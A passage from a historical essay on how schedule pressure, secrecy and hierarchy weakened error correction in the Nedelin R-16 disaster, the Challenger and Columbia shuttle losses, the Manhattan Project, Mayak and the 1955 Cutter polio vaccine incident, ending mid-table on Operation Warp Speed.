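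*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick et al., 2015) concludes from interviews, published sources and the order of events that cultural and political influences were primary causes. The details above fit that conclusion, but it was also the study's starting hypothesis, and a study of one accident can't show how often the same politics produced a safe launch. Some of the causes were also ordinary, such as a poorly tested control panel and a switch left in the wrong position.

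### An inquiry without punishment

The response after the explosion was much better than the decisions before it. In the bunker, the crew chief shouted at his men not to touch the main control panel, so that investigators could see how the switches were set. In a signed message to the Kremlin that same night, Yangel reported 100 or more casualties, including several dozen dead. He did not play down the disaster, although a fire visible 50 kilometres away was harder to hide than the famine in Xinyang.

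Khrushchev sent a commission led by Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state. It arrived the next morning. According to his son, Khrushchev warned its members not to rush to judgment. Under Stalin, the engineers could have expected arrest, but Brezhnev told the staff that the commission did not intend to punish anyone, since the guilty had already been punished.

The commission traced the fire to a design fault in the control system that allowed the engine valve to open before launch. No earlier test had revealed the fault. It also found that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the sequencer before switching on the batteries. Although the chief manager was a dead marshal and national hero, the commission was fairly blunt in criticizing the test's managers for overconfidence about such a complex missile and for making decisions without thorough analysis.

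But the conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not address the deadline or the calls from Moscow, and the investigators, all senior officials, were in a poor position to raise either. One of them, Konstantin Rudnev, headed the state committee for defence technology, and his deputy had been deputy chairman of the test commission. The investigators also recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming flight tests in November, so the work was still being rushed after the accident.

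The program took longer than expected. The second R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. KPI's account describes the launch as a success, while Lorenzo von Matterhorn describes it as a failure in which nobody died. They may be applying different standards, since a test missile can leave the pad safely and still miss its target. The R-16's later deployment is better evidence that the engineers corrected its faults. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, the missile entered service in November 1961, and the Soviet Union had deployed 202 by 1965.

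Even after the disaster, the R-16 first flew five months before the original target of July 1961, so haste does not always defeat itself. A calmer program might have flown it just as early. Nedelin's gamble killed people but did not delay the missile past its target, and a government that counted only missiles could have judged it a success.

### Three decades of secrecy

Soviet newspapers announced on 26 October that Nedelin had died in an air crash and mentioned no one else. Officials advised the families of the other dead to tell the same story, and gave them pensions and a choice of city to live in. Survivors were not free to discuss the accident until 1990.

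Secrecy interfered with medical care within hours. When buses brought the first survivors to the local hospital, officials refused to tell the doctors which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients until the doctors had asked several times. The doctors were treating Soviet soldiers on a closed Soviet base, so it is hard to see how withholding the name served security. Of the 49 people admitted, 16 died over the following months, and it is impossible to know whether the delay contributed to any of those deaths.

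Foreigners soon learned the outline of the disaster. An Italian news agency reported in December 1960 that Nedelin had died in a rocket explosion. An intelligence report by the CIA (1961) correctly described a launch meant as a "gift" for the anniversary and a second stage that ignited too early, but wrongly reported a nuclear engine and about 300 deaths. By October 1965 the agency had linked the explosion to the R-16, although some independent experts in the West still believed that a rocket bound for Mars had blown up. Secrecy therefore protected technical details for a few years, but it kept the disaster from the Soviet public far longer than from the CIA.

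Official Soviet media first described the accident in April 1989, in the magazine *Ogonyok*. The article called the work on the fuelled missile "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. The article also mentioned welding, which the later reconstructions leave out.

The number of dead is still disputed. An official list from 28 October 1960 records 74 people killed on the pad and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 who died later and two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the perimeter, for a total of 92. A Russian state commission in 1994 counted only four later deaths, for a total of 78, which the Russian Emergencies Ministry still gave as the official figure in 2024. Chertok puts the toll at 126. According to Smolchenko, the Russian space agency cited that figure on the fiftieth anniversary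 but said the toll could be anywhere from 60 to 150. The figure of 126 is close to 123, the total killed and injured on the 1960 list, so somebody may have counted the injured as dead. The figure of 92 has the clearest basis, though nobody has explained why the two official counts of hospital deaths differ by twelve.

### Did secrecy cause later accidents?

If Soviet launch crews could not read about the disaster, they may have repeated its mistakes in any of three later accidents. On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the disaster, a fire in an underground silo at Baikonur killed seven or eight people working on Korolev's R-9A. RussianSpaceWeb describes an explosion on another Baikonur pad that killed one person in July 1968. The deadliest of the three was on 18 March 1980, when a rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and killed 48 people.

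Abiin and colleagues found that the unsafe management behind the 1960 disaster continued to threaten Soviet rocketry. That is plausible, but it does not show that secrecy caused any particular accident, and the technical causes suggest that it did not. Boltenko attributes the 1963 fire to a build-up of oxygen in the silo, so a full account of the R-16's sequencer would not have helped the people there.

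The people in charge of later launches also knew about the 1960 disaster, regardless of what the newspapers printed. Mrykin, who had taken Yangel for a cigarette that day, chaired the commission that cleared the 1968 rocket for its pad. When Boltenko arrived at Baikonur in July 1964, he first noticed the two mass graves from 1960 and 1963. A former classmate had told him about the disaster and warned him not to repeat it. A young officer can learn from such gossip that fuelled missiles are dangerous, but he is unlikely to learn the order in which to reset a sequencer and connect a battery.

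The general lesson about keeping people away from a fuelled rocket is more likely to have been lost. To test that, a historian would need to know who received Brezhnev's report and what safety rules were in place at Baikonur in 1963 and at Plesetsk in 1980. That evidence is missing, so the link between secrecy and the later deaths is only a reasonable suspicion.

Blaming the ground crew for the 1980 rocket explosion at Plesetsk did clearer harm than keeping the 1960 disaster secret. Brezhnev's commission had identified a design fault in the 1960 case, but the 1980 inquiry, reportedly under political pressure to spare the factory, blamed unauthorized actions by a member of the crew. In July 1981 another crew narrowly avoided the same kind of explosion. Investigators then found that the fuel filters contained lead solder, which can set off an explosion on contact with the rocket's hydrogen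 peroxide. This probably caused the 1980 explosion. Rockets of the same type had kept flying during the sixteen months when the crew was officially blamed.

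## The Challenger and Columbia accidents in an open society

NASA lost two space shuttles with everyone aboard, Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003. Before each accident, engineers had worried about the part that failed, and they could say so without fear of arrest. Their warnings still did not get through, so schedule pressure can defeat warnings even in an open society.

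The pressure on Challenger came largely from NASA's own promises. NASA had presented the shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach space, so the shuttle had to fly often. In 1985 NASA published a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the result of a public inquiry that President Reagan ordered, says that NASA managed nine flights in 1985 and that even those strained its resources. Some contractors' employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more.

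### The call on the night before the launch

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

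On 27 January NASA postponed the launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. The forecast for the new launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked to talk to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. After a short first call, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not warn Aldrich.

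The main call began at 8:45 p.m. At the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had afterwards found jet-black soot behind the first ring, where hot gas had blown past it. When someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. He couldn't put a number on the danger when asked to. He had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rubber recovers its shape.

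Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster program, backed him. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, argued that Thiokol's data didn't change the case for flying. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April, though he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him.

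Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but Thiokol's discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. When Kilminster read out the recommendation at about 11 p.m., Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

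Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, the roles switched without his noticing, and he was trying to prove that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody could have proved it, since earlier flights with damaged O-rings had come back safely. When the data are inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses, so the switch decided the matter without any new evidence about the O-rings.

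The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell told NASA it could not assure that the ice on the launch tower was safe, and NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. The ice turned out not to have contributed to the accident.

The warning about the O-rings got weaker as it moved up through management. Thiokol's engineers had said not to launch. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that the matter was resolved. Aldrich heard nothing about it, although Mulloy had telephoned him at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy later testified that he considered the O-ring issue closed and a matter for his own level. In Prendergast's model, subordinates shade their reports to please a boss, but here the warning could weaken just because each manager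 thought the argument was over.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. Unlike the officers around Marshal Nedelin, Thiokol had the power to stop the launch, because Hardy would not overrule the company. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way in order to "accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Hardy's remark had much effect on him, but a company that depends on one buyer can tell what that buyer wants without being threatened.

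### The flights that nobody counted

During the call, the managers looked only at the flights that had damaged O-rings in these joints. There were seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | With damage | Without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 17 |

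All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 15% of the warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include those four is about 1 in 300. Leaving out the undamaged flights was the same mistake as studying only projects that end in disaster.

The table makes the answer look easier than it was. The commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the results. A leak test was also a suspected cause of the damage. Only one of the first nine flights had damaged a ring in these joints, and damage became much more common after technicians raised the pressure of the test, which blew holes in the protective putty. But the forecast was more than 25 degrees colder than any previous launch, so nobody had flight data for those conditions. Boisjoly and Lund said so, and that was a good enough reason to wait for a warmer day.

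### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

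Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers about the risk. For the main engines, engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. The range safety officer took the most sensible approach, which was to count past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring this below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a rocket carrying people must have a chance of success very close to 1, but the need for a safe rocket is not evidence that the rocket is safe.

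The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and was lost twice, or about once in every 68 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman also found a part of NASA where standards had not slipped. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would. It had found only about six errors at that stage, and it treated any such error as very serious. These programmers worked for the same agency under the same flight schedule, so the schedule alone did not make lower standards inevitable. However, managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because they were expensive and the software had such a good record.

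### Normalization of deviance

Thiokol's designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one. Engineers then showed in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal, and calculated that flights would burn away 0.090 inches at most. They therefore treated the damage as acceptable and spoke of a safety margin. Feynman objected that if a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge's beam, the design has failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a different joint, more than double the latest predicted maximum of 0.070 inches, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

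The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People find something the design does not allow, study it, find a reason to accept it once, and write the reason down. When nothing bad happens, the exception becomes the standard for judging the next, slightly larger one. Each step goes through the official reviews, and nobody needs to feel they are gambling.

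Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find misconduct, in line with the more common view that they understood the danger and broke the rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, even the teleconference followed NASA's normal practice, which required numbers, and Boisjoly didn't have them. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission was harsher, finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

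There is good evidence for Vaughan's view. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying in ordinary weather, and he gave the reasons in one of the charts he showed that night. But the managers had been given warnings. In a July 1985 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly told Thiokol that it risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" Marshall also seems to have broken at least one rule. After the April 1985 flight it placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report such constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Rogers Commission found that nobody outside Marshall had been told.

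The damage came to seem acceptable through normalization, and nobody higher up questioned it because Marshall had a habit of keeping problems inside the center. The distinction matters for prevention because punishing rule-breakers would have discouraged the hidden waivers, but it does little about people who sincerely believe they are following the rules.

Safety officers should have caught both problems, but no one thought to invite any to the teleconference. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. At headquarters, only two people worked on shuttle reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

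### Columbia and the February 2004 date

By 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget. The White House agreed to consider a larger station only if NASA first finished a reduced version on time and within budget. NASA calculated that it could launch the last American piece, a connecting module called Node 2, by 19 February 2004. Sean O'Keefe, who had presented these terms to Congress, soon became head of NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the agency as on probation. An outside task force warned that the date was risky, but managers dismissed such doubts. They had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the launch.

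Columbia's last flight was a science mission that did not visit the station. But NASA needed the orbiter back for a station flight that October, so a delay to the science mission would have delayed the station flight too.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the hole during re-entry and the wing failed. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design rules did not allow it, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. A large piece had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Node 2 launch date encouraged managers to keep flying after the October incident.

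Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after the launch but could not tell how much damage it had done. They tried at least three times, by different routes, to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. On 22 January the chair of the mission management team, Linda Ham, ended the effort after finding no one who would call the pictures a formal requirement. As with Challenger, engineers had to prove the danger, but they needed the pictures to show damage, and managers wanted evidence of damage before they would request pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible but never sent it. The pictures might have saved the crew, because the board later worked out a rescue and a repair that had some chance of success.

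### What the inquiries changed

Both inquiries were quick and frank. Thiokol's engineers and managers contradicted each other in public hearings within a month of the Challenger accident, and the commission delivered its report on 6 June 1986, after a little over four months. The Columbia board took less than seven months. By contrast, Soviet readers waited more than 28 years for a magazine article about the Nedelin disaster. Openness also gave witnesses some protection. Allan McDonald of Thiokol had argued against the Challenger launch and testified about it. The company took away much of his authority, but after protests in Congress it put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

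The new joint never caused another accident. NASA also created a safety office at headquarters, then flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle. If the true risk was Feynman's 1 in 100 per flight, a run that long would happen about 42% of the time by luck, so it was weaker evidence that the reforms had worked than it seemed. Meanwhile the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by over 40% in a decade, and a 1995 review called the vehicle mature and about as safe as it could be.

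Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had no independent safety program. The shuttle program funded the safety staff who were checking it, even though NASA had long run a confidential system for reporting airline incidents. The board complained that NASA's improvements tended to "atrophy with time". An inquiry can settle why a joint failed, but budget and schedule pressure returns every year. Open government creates some of that pressure. The Node 2 launch date, for example, grew out of a public effort to make NASA keep its promises to Congress.

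The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal. The most important for error correction was an independent technical authority, made up of engineers with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers of them. Mulloy had been able to waive his own launch constraint while also responsible for having the boosters ready. Under the new arrangement, a manager with a schedule to keep would have to request a waiver from engineers who were not responsible for the schedule. NASA adopted a version of this that gives engineering, safety and medical officials their own funding and a separate reporting line to the agency's leadership.

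NASA's new system for handling dissent had its first big test in June 2006. Large pieces of foam had fallen off again on the first flight after Columbia, and NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against the next launch. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision knew about the objections, explained his reasons publicly and took responsibility. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well. The new system had brought the objections to Griffin, but it did not give the two officials the power to stop the launch.

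The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident without losing a crew, and retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of losing the crew on each flight, the chance of completing all 22 safely was 80%.

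## Crash programs that kept some of their checks: atomic bombs and vaccines

The Manhattan Project had more of the conditions that damage error correction than NASA did. It was secret and in a great hurry, and one army general, Leslie Groves, ran all of it. Its scientists still found a fatal flaw in one of their bomb designs a year before the first test, and Groves gave his superiors a new timetable within weeks. But the project also left workers at one of its plants unaware that their materials could kill them.

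### A bomb design that failed in time

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which is made in reactors. William Wilcox, a chemist at the bomb project's plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, told Voices of the Manhattan Project that the project's managers were committed to both routes by the summer of 1942. They did not yet know how to separate the uranium or how big the reactors would have to be.

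The Manhattan Project's leaders also stopped work on some methods. Richard Feynman, then a graduate student, worked at Princeton on a separation method that the project eventually rejected. His *Los Alamos From Below* describes his shock at how the reviewing committee worked. Each member made his point once, the others remembered it, and the chairman picked the best argument. The Princeton team then moved to Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Its members still had jobs after their method was rejected, so they had little reason to defend it.

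The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Los Alamos planned to use this design for both materials. The physicist Emilio Segrè spent a year measuring how often plutonium split by itself, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*. He used small samples made in a cyclotron, a laboratory machine that produces tiny amounts. When plutonium from a reactor arrived in 1944, it contained much more of another isotope, plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would explode only weakly. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this problem, but the amount of plutonium-240 was a surprise, according to a letter in Physics Today.

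The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. The alternative was implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives so quickly that stray neutrons matter much less. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, then reorganized the whole laboratory around it. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Seth Neddermeyer had tested implosion in relative obscurity because the head of weapons engineering preferred guns. The mathematician John von Neumann had made a stronger case for it in late 1943. On 7 August 1944, Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and implosion bombs in spring 1945 only if experiments went well. The first implosion bomb exploded in the desert on 16 July 1945.

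Groves could more easily admit that one route to the bomb had failed because the uranium gun still worked. Marshal Nedelin had no second missile ready, so draining the first meant missing his deadline. Luck also helped, since a manager less tolerant of parallel efforts might have cancelled Neddermeyer's work in 1943.

### Argument inside the fence

Groves wanted strict compartmentalization, but Oppenheimer got permission to relax it inside Los Alamos, where scientists from different groups met at a weekly colloquium to discuss each other's problems. This was rather like the open collaboration in Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, but limited to people inside the laboratory.

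Junior physicists at Los Alamos could argue with their superiors about physics. Feynman called Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, crazy, and Bethe made him a group leader. But Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist there, asked to see Feynman before meeting the senior staff because, as Bohr's son explained, Feynman was the only one who wasn't afraid to call his father's ideas crazy. Distinguished physicists became yes-men in front of Bohr, even though he had no power to punish them and did not want their agreement.

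Feynman also saw work speed up after secrecy was relaxed. The army had assigned bright young technicians to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, and the group finished nine problems in the next three months. Not all of this ninefold gain came from the explanation, because Feynman had also replaced a distracted supervisor and the group had begun running several problems at once. But the technicians also invented a better way to correct errors. They noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only neighbouring cards on the next pass, so they reran about ten cards around the mistake instead of all fifty.

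This openness also exposed secrets to spies, as Groves had feared. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who heard many of the discussions, was passing the implosion design to the Soviet Union.

Edward Teller raised the most alarming technical objection in 1942, when he suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat from that fusion might make more of them fuse, until the reaction spread around the world. Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. The reaction could spread only if fusion added more energy to the hot air than the air lost as radiation. Teller and two colleagues later wrote up a version of the calculation that made very pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

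The physicists took the objection seriously and got the right answer, but nobody outside the project checked it. Their written report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Good physicists can overlook a reaction, as Los Alamos designers did in 1954 when they assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to a hydrogen bomb's yield. The bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

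### What the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know

Oak Ridge, which was separating the uranium, kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. Segrè insisted on going there to see why, although the army wanted to keep all information about the bomb at Los Alamos. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but they didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and kill everyone nearby.

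Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to explain them. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, partly because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the plant's staff the rules but not the physics behind them. Oppenheimer had prepared him for this, and Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood how the material worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then formed groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

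Feynman told this story decades later to entertain an audience, and he may have embellished it. The National Park Service confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. In his account, the secrecy rules hid the danger from the officers who enforced them as well as from the workers. Safety rules alone would have been poor protection, because nobody could have written a rule for every stack of boxes.

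Two experts at Los Alamos died after accidents with the same plutonium core, although both understood the danger very well. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working at night with only a guard present, dropped a metal brick onto an assembly around the core and started a chain reaction. He died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The fighting had stopped before either accident, so secrecy and wartime haste explain little. The laboratory had let experts rely on steady hands. After Slotin's accident it stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

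### Dissent about the goal

The project was much worse at handling objections to its purpose. Feynman had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But in August 1944, Groves and the army's chief of staff agreed that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready and that Japan would probably be the target. Neither man had a reason to ask the scientists whether they still wanted to take part. When it became clear that Germany had no bomb, one Los Alamos physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

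Leo Szilard had helped start the American effort in 1939. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer discouraged people at Los Alamos from circulating the petition. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to the war secretary's office, but Truman was abroad and never saw it.

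The government did ask a few scientists for advice, and in June a panel of four, including Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Truman might well have ignored the petition even if it had reached him in time. But the chain of command let technical objections reach people who could act on them because those objections helped produce a working bomb. It delayed Szilard's objection, which threatened that aim, until it was too late to affect the decision.

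### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

In the Soviet Union, attacking a theory could be a way to get ahead. After Lysenko's victory over the geneticists in August 1948, officials and physicists began planning a similar national meeting on physics. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, traced the preparations through party and academy archives. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences' hold on journals and money, and some used the preparations to accuse its leading members of philosophical "idealism" and disloyalty. The organizing committee met 41 times and planned for 600 participants. Its draft resolution accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of servility to the West. Kojevnikov thinks the meeting, had it been held, would more likely have reordered the profession than banned relativity or quantum mechanics.

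The meeting was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never took place. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* repeats the popular explanation that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, warned the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the bomb depended on the theories under attack. Kojevnikov found no document to support this. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and was in a weak position to make demands. The archives show that the party's propaganda chief recommended a postponement on 9 April without naming a new date, the party Secretariat agreed, and by October officials had filed the plan as cancelled.

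Kojevnikov suspects that the academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, arranged this by quiet intrigue, but that is also an inference. A private talk between Kurchatov and Beria might have left no document either. Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists did use the bomb effectively as a shield during the 1940s and 1950s.

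There is better evidence that the bomb protected individual people. Kojevnikov himself notes that the committee's critics left the bomb project's staff alone. Yuli Khariton, the chief weapon designer, could telephone Beria and say he needed someone the police meant to exile, according to his *Obituary* in The Independent. Landau called the survival of Soviet physics the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. The protection had limits. The famous physicist Peter Kapitza quarrelled with Beria over how to run the bomb project and lost his institute in 1946, though he kept his life and freedom.

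Unlike Lysenko's patrons, Beria also had a reason to want accurate science, because a nuclear explosion could not be faked the way a farm's harvest report could. The first Soviet bomb, tested successfully on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American design that Fuchs had supplied, because Soviet leaders preferred a proven bomb to an untried one of their own.

### Mayak

The plutonium for that bomb came from Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant released about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Officials later moved about 7,500 people away from the river, usually without telling them why. In the plant's early years many workers received very high radiation doses, and doctors diagnosed more than a thousand of them with chronic radiation sickness.

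On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded. Its cooling system had failed, and the instruments that should have warned the staff were not working properly. The waste heated up and dried out, leaving explosive salts. About a tenth of the radioactivity drifted in a plume about 300 kilometres long, over land where roughly 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved the 1,100 people from the worst-hit villages within about ten days, but took until 1959 to move most of the 10,000 or so they eventually evacuated. They did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

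These were often the same managers who had produced sound plutonium on a very tight schedule. Beria would know if they got the reactor physics wrong, because the bomb would fail, but the harm from a poisoned river appeared slowly, among people who did not know what was in the water and had nobody to complain to. American officials also kept quiet about contamination. In December 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Mayak did far more damage, but in both countries secrecy kept outsiders who would have objected from finding out.

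### The polio vaccine of 1955

American health officials had the opposite problem with the polio vaccine, because millions of parents were watching and wanted it at once. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for its development and for an excellent field trial in 1954, which had 1.8 million participants according to Kurlander and Juhl (2020). On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day.

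Jonas Salk's vaccine consisted of poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. He expected the amount of live virus to fall at a steady, predictable rate, so some extra days of treatment should have left a wide margin of safety. In the factories, the amount did not always fall that way. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) acknowledged that manufacturers had often found live virus after treatment should have killed all of it. Regulators hadn't known, because companies had to submit records only for batches they wanted to sell. Records of the discarded batches would have helped reveal the problem, as data from the undamaged shuttle flights would have before Challenger.

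Testing the finished vaccine was not enough to catch the problem. Suppose a 100-litre batch contains 100 live virus particles. A 100-millilitre test has only about a 10% chance of including one, but the batch makes 100,000 one-millilitre doses, and about 100 of those contain live virus. The Public Health Service also did less of its own testing in 1955 than in the 1954 trial, when three laboratories checked every batch. In 1955 it released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records, and completed its own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half. *Time* pointed out that the 1955 vaccine was therefore not the same as the one used in 1954.

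The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, found that samples from Cutter Laboratories in California had paralysed monkeys. Her supervisor never told the licensing committee about her finding, according to *Bernice Eddy*, a short online biography from Infinite Women.

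About 400,000 people, mostly young schoolchildren, received Cutter's vaccine. Within a month they were developing polio at a rate of 17 per 100,000, compared with less than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers' vaccines. Of 55 paralysed patients with complete records, 43 first lost movement in the injected limb. Dhawan and colleagues put the eventual toll at 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. Federal investigators counted 260 polio cases, including milder ones, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. Of those patients, 94 had received the vaccine, and the rest were relatives and neighbours who caught the virus.

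The government stopped the harm quickly. The surgeon general asked Cutter to recall its vaccine on 27 April, the day after officials learned of six cases, and suspended the whole program on 7 May. Manufacturers then had to test larger samples, pass two successive tests for live virus, and test again after bottling. The Public Health Service created a stronger regulatory division and a permanent polio surveillance unit.

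### Operation Warp Speed

The historian Nathaniel Moir, in *To Boldly Remember Where We Have Already Been* (2020), compared this episode with the race for a COVID-19 vaccine and warned that haste in mass production had caused the Cutter outbreak. Another historian, David Oshinsky, told Michigan Public (2021) that "Operation Warp Speed" was an unfortunate name because it suggested that speed came before everything else.

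A company normally waits for trial results before it builds factories and makes millions of doses, because most experimental vaccines fail. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to build the factories and make the doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. The program backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so it could continue if one failed. When the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK produced a weak response in older people, the companies delayed it, and work on the other vaccines continued.

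The polio foundation had also risked money by ordering enough vaccine for nine million children before the trial results were known. The more important difference was what happened between the results and the first public injections.

| | Polio vaccine | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
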